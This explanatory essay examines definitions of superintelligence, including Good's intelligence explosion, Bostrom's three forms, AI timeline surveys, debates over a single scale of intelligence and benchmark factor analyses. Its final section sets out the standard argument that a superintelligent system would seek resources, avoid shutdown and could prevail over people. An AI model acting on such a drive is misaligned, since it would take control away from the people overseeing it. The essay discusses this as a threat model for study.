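Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person, so it could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes a forecast that it was "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

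The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a machine that meets the full definition. In an earlier version, from *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good argued that the explosion would begin as soon as a machine was good enough at designing machines. Such a machine could be very bad at other tasks, such as writing novels. Forecasters who take the argument seriously therefore watch AI's ability to do AI research more closely than its general abilities.

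Good moved quickly from a machine that surpasses any one person to one that surpasses a whole industry. Thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system, so a machine that designs better than any one of them might still design worse than all of them together. Its owners could run thousands of copies, which would match the whole group if they worked well together.

The argument also leaves open how fast this would happen. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes the popular version, in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes some threshold. The speed depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. Suppose AI doubles the pace of AI research in one year. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 3.2 years, and even an endless series would take only about 3.3 years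 (1 divided by 0.3). If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take about 26 years.

Both ratios come from *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group's earlier model implied a ratio of roughly 0.7. Its newer model has a middle estimate of 1.2 for a case in which AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments, with no extra chips. Successive doublings still got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, so the group could not rule an intelligence explosion in or out.

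By late 2026, part of Good's loop was running. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. But one doubling isn't enough to predict whether the next will take more time or less.

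### Bostrom's definition and three forms

Many people take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes a passage in which Bostrom deliberately leaves open how a superintelligence works and whether it has conscious experience. Consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but Bostrom was writing about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

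The definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence must work, so it could cover an enhanced brain or an organisation as well as a computer program. It would even cover the giant look-up table that Ned Block argued was not intelligent, if the table's answers were good enough.

Bostrom's definition requires less breadth than Good's. "Virtually all" allows a few weaknesses, and someone has to decide which domains are "of interest". Bostrom has a separate category, domain-specific superintelligence, for systems that far surpass people in one area. Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples.

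Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. To a copy of a student's mind running 10,000 times as fast, the outside world would seem almost frozen. The copy would finish a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours, plus any time it had to wait for experiments.

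A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo require that their joint performance vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many general domains. Companies and scientific fields are collective intelligences, but they can't meet this condition because they are current systems themselves. A research institute with a billion well-coordinated scientists might meet it.

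A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The idea is usually explained by comparing humans with other animals. No number of chimpanzees could prove Pythagoras's theorem, however long they had, so the human advantage over them is not just speed or numbers. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to define. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, call it "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a human mind, which assumes the reader already knows what intelligence is.

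Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually create the other two, so they would differ only in what they could do at first. He was also confident that machines could go well beyond brains, because computer components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, machines don't have to fit inside a skull, and people can copy and edit their software.

It is less clear how much a collective gains from extra members. As the guide points out, someone who thinks ten times as fast can find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist had fallen at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of organising research, since nobody can read and sort so many papers. Another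 reader, who had worked on graphene, argued, as Chollet does, that each discovery makes the next one harder. The Nobel-winning graphene experiment was fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable one required a delicate stack of several materials. Minds that could share memories directly might solve the problem of organisation, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

### Better than whom?

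People who define superintelligence today disagree most about whom it has to outperform. Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft applies the word to systems that far surpass people at some tasks, such as diagnosing disease. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it much more strictly in the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), as AI that is "better than the best humans at every mental task". At the same event, Eric Schmidt defined it as intelligence greater than "the sum of what humans can do".

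Some writers on AI risk have started using the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that could outthink all of humanity working together. They want a separate name because others now call much weaker systems superintelligent.

Three examples show how far apart these definitions are: a pocket calculator, Anthropic's Claude as of late 2026, and a million copies of an excellent physicist's mind, each thinking 100 times as fast as the original. Soares described something similar in the debate, saying that companies hope to run a million fast copies of an AI smarter than Einstein.

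| What the system must exceed | Calculator | Claude | A million fast physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at some tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans, greatly, in virtually all domains (Bostrom) | No | No | Probably, after some study |
| The best human at every mental task (Soares) | No | No | Doubtful |
| All humans combined (Schmidt) | No | No | Depends on how one combines them |
| Humanity working together | No | No | Depends on how well the copies cooperate |

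A calculator meets the weakest definition of superintelligence because it does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person. Superintelligence has existed for decades under this definition, so people who use the word this way have to specify the task.

Claude's abilities are much more impressive but still uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that current models still lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. One such weakness is enough to fail Soares's test, which allows no exceptions. Claude also fails Bostrom's test, because learning on the job matters in nearly every domain.

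The physicists could soon make up for a lack of knowledge, since ten years of study would take each of them about five weeks, but a lack of talent might hold them back for longer. If the original physicist had no ear for music, none of the million copies would either, and the best human composer would beat them all. They would therefore fail Soares's test while probably passing Bostrom's, which allows a few weak areas. Conversely, a system slightly better than the best human at everything would pass Soares's test but fail Bostrom's, which requires it to "greatly" exceed humans. The definitions can therefore be ordered only roughly.

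Schmidt's definition depends on what "sum" means. If it means total hours of thought, the copies are equal to 100 million physicists, which is far more than the world has but only a little over 1% of its population. If it means everything that at least one person can do, the tone-deaf physicists fail again, and Schmidt's standard is close to Soares's. If it means what everyone could do by working together, Schmidt's standard is the same as the one for overwhelming superintelligence.

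That last standard also rises over time, because humanity working together can use its tools, which now include Claude. A system that could have outthought everyone in 2020 might not outthink people who have strong AI of their own.

Most of these definitions do not say how large the margin has to be, but AI Futures Project does. It requires a superintelligence to be ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 at some task and the best human scores 130, a superintelligence needs 190. This standard is precise for tasks with a good scale, but few people would know how to measure twice the gap between an average novelist and a great one.

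### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

Small differences in wording can also move forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a separate group of 774 were asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

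The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. A similar gap appeared in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put even odds for every task about 45 years away and even odds of automating all labour 122 years away.

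Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but they suggest several possible explanations. The group asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may have pictured more physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

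Neither date is a typical researcher's answer. Each person paired three years with three probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The others received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For machines doing every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years when people supplied years and after 34 years when they supplied probabilities, even though the definition was the same.

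Respondents also seem not to have worked through what "every task" includes. They gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050, which is three years after the date for every task. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording was not quite parallel, but the order still makes little sense. The 2050 date was also far too late. Patel notes that an AI solved one of the Millennium problems in 88 hours in autumn 2026.

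An AI that outperforms workers at every task may still fall short of superintelligence as Good or Bostrom defined it, since both require it to exceed humans by a wide margin. The median researcher surveyed gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching that milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### What the forecasts of 2026 are about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most detailed definitions of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The institute's own panel decides by majority vote when these conditions have been met.

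The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, so they are earlier than the overall forecasts would be. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' overall odds reach 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065. A footnote on the same page describes the milestone differently, as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

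Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Two weeks later he hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

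| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | More competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 (median) |

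Differences in wording can't explain the gap between Patel's forecast and the panel's. Patel compares AI with the best experts, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and still expects it about twenty years sooner. The panel's conditions on price and availability might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Timing may explain more, because the panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind. Its members were also already underestimating how quickly AI would progress. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

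Patel and Erdil are harder to compare. Erdil's 20% covers only one route to expert-level AI and stops at the start of 2029, while Patel's forecast runs to 2030 and gives no probability. "Full automation" sounds like the survey question about occupations and may include physical work. If so, Erdil could accept that AI will outperform every expert at desk work well before 2040. An April 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil as a guest, has a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's view has probably changed a lot since then, but it is hard to say how much because the milestones are different.

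Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about the substance of Good's argument. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and little new data from the world. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could. They would therefore give different dates even if they used the same definitions.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, uses a different kind of milestone. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This milestone measures intelligence by what it could accomplish against opposition, so when an AI reaches it depends on the government's defences as well as on the AI.

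The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using "AGI" and instead forecasts several narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo expected this in mid-2028 and a colleague expected it in mid-2030. In late 2025, that colleague gave a 60% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. Two people who agree on the whole forecast could still give dates several years apart for the arrival of advanced AI, if one means the automated coder and the other means superintelligence.

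### More intelligent, or better equipped?

Some critics think "superintelligence" is the wrong word for any of these systems. People who predict superintelligence usually point to faster processing, larger memories, and copies that share what they learn. The critics regard these as improvements in equipment. They argue that a fast mind with a large memory would still do the kind of thinking that people do, just as a crane lifts more than a person without performing a new kind of lifting. They add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so humans should in principle be able to understand anything a machine discovers.

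Two earlier definitions partly support them. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the actions it chooses, and the environment doesn't change while the agent is deciding. A copy of a mind that makes the same choices a thousand times as fast therefore gets the same score. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing time. Under either definition, extra speed raises the score only if the system uses it to choose or learn better.

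But a system with more time can usually choose better, because it can check its work, try more approaches and study subjects it would otherwise have skipped. Bostrom's definition also concerns performance, which includes finishing before the answer is needed. The objection applies only to someone who thinks intelligence depends on how a mind works, and Bostrom deliberately took no position on that.

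The distinction between equipment and intelligence is also hard to draw in animals. Human brains have the same kinds of cells as chimpanzee brains, but more of them. Someone could call the extra cells better equipment, yet everyone still considers people more intelligent than chimpanzees. The critics would need to explain why more neurons can make a mind more intelligent but more chips can't.

The point about explanation is true in principle but can fail in practice. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. Someone reading one line per second without stopping would need about 200 days to finish it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, or about 21 hours of reading at the same pace.

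## The objection that intelligence has no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence, unlike height, is not a single quantity. Anyone who calls a machine more intelligent than any human seems to assume that it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on one line, with narrow AI near the bottom, AGI about level with humans, and superintelligence far above. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially rely on this model, because a graph of the growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

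### Familiar and strange intelligence

It is hard to see how anyone would place a system on a single scale of intelligence. Someone could list the kinds of mental task, give each a weight, test the system on all of them and combine the results into a score, but different and equally reasonable weights could produce a very different score. Using humans as the standard doesn't help much, because human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold only a few things in mind at once.

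The weights would matter less if one underlying ability explained success at everything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and it is not clear that this draws on the same ability as solving word puzzles. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter tried to derive the weights from the length of each environment's description, but changing the programming language used for the descriptions can reverse their ranking of two agents, which rather supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

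The philosopher Susan Schneider had already criticised the linear model in "The Global Brain Argument". She uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks but falls well below them at others, and she counts chatbots among them. A developer would have to make a chatbot worse at many things to give it a normal person's pattern of abilities. She therefore warns against waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near.

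Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and also deny that intelligence has a well-defined maximum or human level. If it did, AI could skip the human *pattern* of abilities and still pass through a human *level*, just as a hiker can take any path up a mountain but still has to pass three-quarters of its height.

They propose calling an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It can be familiar in its behaviour, its inner workings, or both. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI stranger than either.

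The lack of a single scale affects what one mistake can show about a system's intelligence. Researchers have made tiny changes to photographs, invisible to people, that cause an image classifier to give absurd answers. Critics took this as proof that the classifier understood nothing, but a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that neither a bizarre failure at one task nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has broad ability.

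The point about failure is right for isolated errors but weaker when many other tasks depend on the missing ability. A system that misreads one doctored photograph may still do office work well, but one that forgets each day's instructions overnight will struggle at most jobs.

### Crane and Mitchell

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind, told Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think unintelligently and still be thinking, so to call someone intelligent is to judge how well they think, and intelligence has no hidden nature for researchers to discover. If he is right, AI cannot fulfil Li's hope that it will find out what intelligence is, although scientists can still study particular mental capacities. Crane concludes that there is no scale of intelligence running from a bacterium up to the philosopher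 David Chalmers, and that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by contrast, treat intelligence as a real capacity with very many dimensions. Crane's conclusion about superintelligence does not follow from his premise alone. "Good at chess" is evaluative too, yet ratings rank chess players quite well. Bostrom also defined superintelligence by cognitive performance, which depends on the capacities Crane accepts.

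In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants to adapt the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, which, like AI, can't explain their answers. As a caution, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof, but was watching the people asking the questions for small movements.

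Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly argue that tests can unfairly fail strange systems, while the horse Clever Hans shows that a system can also pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. In Mitchell's own studies of ARC puzzles, models reached right answers through unintended rules. Her argument is compatible with a scale of intelligence, provided that researchers first establish what the tests measure.

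### Weaknesses that have come and gone

In July 2026, the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed strangely uneven. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored poorly on the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI notes that no leading model had got past the first level of one of these games under the official set-up. Much of Sol's weakness came from the test software, since the model solved all six levels of that game once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

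Other weaknesses have also had short lives:

| Reported weakness | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting (Schneider's example) | GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025 for reading and writing, which include counting letters |
| Learning unfamiliar games | GPT-6.2 scores 100% with memory features, but Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% |
| Learning on the job | Patel still reports this as a limit on how useful models are at work |
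| Manual dexterity | Robotics researchers still treat this as unsolved |

The second row shows that uneven profiles still exist, because both low scorers solve most of the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Even the best models' scores depend on their set-up; GPT-6 Astra scored much lower without OpenAI's memory features.

A particular weakness may be gone in six months, so the case for strange intelligence has to rest on the claim that some weakness will always remain.

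### How researchers look for a general factor

The scores of many models on many benchmarks provide a different kind of evidence. Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to have the same average and spread, and calculate the correlation between each pair. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Its share of the total variance shows how much of the difference between models a single number can capture.

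If every pair among *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, that share is

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the formula gives one-twelfth, or about 8%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives about 81%. The actual figure was 79.4% across 96 model configurations (one model can appear at several reasoning settings).

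Some components will look large by chance, so researchers compare them with components from random tables of the same size. In units where the average component is 1, Zhu's first component had a size of 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second had a size of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first passes this test.

Factor analysis, which is closely related to this method, is meant to separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. Most studies using either method find one dominant dimension. Examples include *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

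| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the methods differ, and the highest comes from the smallest study. One exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors (comprehension, reasoning and language modelling) in 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers applying the method where its preconditions don't hold. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

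### The case for a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the dimensions are weakly related, but among current models they are strongly related. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category.

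Strong correlations between benchmarks also weaken the objection that the weights are arbitrary. Suppose two people each build an index from six of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, with no benchmark in common. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the two indexes will correlate at about 0.96. The choice of weights then hardly affects how the models rank.

A general score is useful for prediction as well. Zhu hid the scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, then predicted them from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for success on harder ones, so people can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy.

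A benchmark average can be a good scale for comparing language models, but it isn't a scale of minds in general, because it stops working once people are included. A typical adult can learn a simple puzzle game but fails graduate chemistry, while some cheap models pass the chemistry and can't learn the game. Whether the adult or the model scores higher depends on how much weight each test gets, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say.

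The first dimension also leaves out some information. Zhu's predictions improved from 77% to 81% with three factors instead of an average, but the average did better under another family of prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a first component that explained only about half the variance and a faint second one. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

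*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that, once the first component is removed, benchmarks mostly correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, and interprets this as a sign of specialisation. But most of the negative correlation is a mathematical effect of removing the component. When a component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation near −0.25 whatever the data. The correlations between particular pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53), although 19 models are too few to be sure.

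### Would size and shared training produce the factor anyway?

If psychologists tested a group of people aged two to twenty, nearly all abilities would correlate, because older children do better at almost everything. Release date has a similar effect on AI benchmark scores. If it explains half the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, it will by itself produce a correlation of 0.5 between them.

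*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the trend over time, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did the same with a factor analysis, and the first factor's share of the *common* variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate of the change is very uncertain, with the data compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. A dominant dimension remained in both analyses. The adjustment may remove too much, because later models really are better.

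Model size may also explain why scores on different tasks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters in a model. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern. A new statistical model that included size also replaced the dominant factor with two of similar strength. However, an analysis that left out size and only converted the scores to a different mathematical scale produced almost the same split, so the conversion was probably the main cause.

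Neither adjustment removes the effects of shared training. Companies train on much of the same internet text, copy one another's methods and aim at the same benchmarks. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success at very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

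The same dispute exists about the human general factor, but AI researchers have the advantage of being able to change one thing in training and see what else improves. Zhu and the others only observed finished models. Some cheaper models do well on ARC puzzles and badly in ARC games, which suggests that the link between abilities is partly contingent, at least for those skills. Larger models do better at almost everything, which suggests the opposite, but this only shows that size is a general *cause* of ability, not that there is one general ability.

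### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun has a different objection to the concept of general intelligence. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that it makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember enough lines of play.

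Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he said brains, like the large models behind today's AI, are approximately Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more impressive that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

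LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, they have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. That sliver is small even among rules that take ten yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, or about 10^308, and no brain could represent more than a tiny fraction of them.

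However, almost all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Failing to learn them does people little harm, so the small fraction they can learn is weak evidence against Hassabis. LeCun's chess example is stronger, because people do want to play chess well. Even in chess, though, people used their broader abilities to build machines that play it for them.

The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI.

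### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills.

They arrived at this goal by asking whether existing definitions are feasible, consistent and assessable. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. Chollet's isn't consistent, because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". The definition in OpenAI's charter isn't assessable, because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

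Their own definition has trouble meeting the same tests. It refers to *any* human task, and a system that can specialise in whatever people ask of it is general in roughly the sense Hassabis meant. They leave "useful" undefined, so somebody still has to choose the tasks and combine the learning speeds. Speed is also a cruder measure than Chollet's, because a system could learn a game quickly by playing millions of simulated rounds in an hour.

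They defend specialisation by arguing that resources are limited, so a system that has to both predict the shapes of proteins and fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist. Their main example is AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system. Results from 2026 are mixed. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that people can run offline, while the two cheaper general models scored under 6% on ARC Prize's own tests. That favours the specialist when computing power is scarce. But Claude, a general-purpose model, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-6.2 got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. With enough resources, a generalist may do better than any specialist yet built.

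### What LeCun's research takes from this

LeCun describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. At Meta, his group replaced the term "AGI" with "advanced machine intelligence". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him asking for systems that learn world models from sensory input, remember consistently and plan. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he argues that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in as much data through vision as the largest language model has from text.

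Li's company builds models that generate worlds people can look at. LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort, because much of what happens in a scene is random detail. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns a scene into a compact description and then predicts how that description will change. A model of a falling cup would need the cup's position and speed, but not the flicker of light on its glaze. The training is self-supervised, meaning the system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, without human labels. This approach fits the emphasis on adaptability, since a system that has already learned how objects behave should need fewer examples to learn a new physical task.

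Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument against language models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models now check and revise their work, so this argument is now weak.

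The case for world models in robotics doesn't depend on the objection that intelligence has no single scale, or on the claim that humans are specialised. Someone who rejects the claim about humans, as Hassabis does, could build the same systems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that their goal doesn't require a particular architecture.

### Beating humans without a scale

Suppose only two abilities matter, and a person scores 60 on the first and 40 on the second.

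| | First ability | Second ability | Equal weights | Second ability counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Machine A | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 38.75 |
| Machine B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Whether machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on how the abilities are weighted, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no fact about which weights are correct. But machine B is better than the person at both abilities, so it is more intelligent under every possible weighting. The same would be true of a machine that was better at all of a thousand abilities. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also compares machines with humans domain by domain, so it needs no single scale. Crane therefore can't infer "no superintelligence" from "no scale".

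Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more cautious. They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human and machine architectures differ, so they think a savant system is much more likely than an all-round superintelligence. A simple calculation gives this forecast some support. If a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at each of 100 independent abilities, it has only a 37% chance of beating them at all 100.

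Abilities are not independent, though, and the quick rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that developers work hardest on whatever their models do badly. A system can also call on specialised programs, so it doesn't need one method that works for everything. And the forecast is only that people will keep some strengths, which may not be the ones that matter. People might remain better at dodging softballs even if AI surpasses them in science, business and strategy.

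Without a scale, nobody can say that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person, or plot an intelligence explosion with intelligence on the vertical axis. Good's argument doesn't need such a plot, because it depends only on how well machines design other machines.

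## The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous

The best-known argument that superintelligence would be dangerous can also do without a single scale of intelligence. It has four premises:

1. AI can come to exceed humans greatly.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most final goals give a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
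4. A system that far exceeded people could prevail over them.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. If all four premises are true, a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, just because people happened to obstruct its goal, even if it didn't hate anyone.

The first premise normally relies on Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion is one way to reach superintelligence, but slower progress could also lead to it. The other premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and some critics think the argument seems to work only because the meaning changes from one premise to the next.

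### Any goal at any level of intelligence

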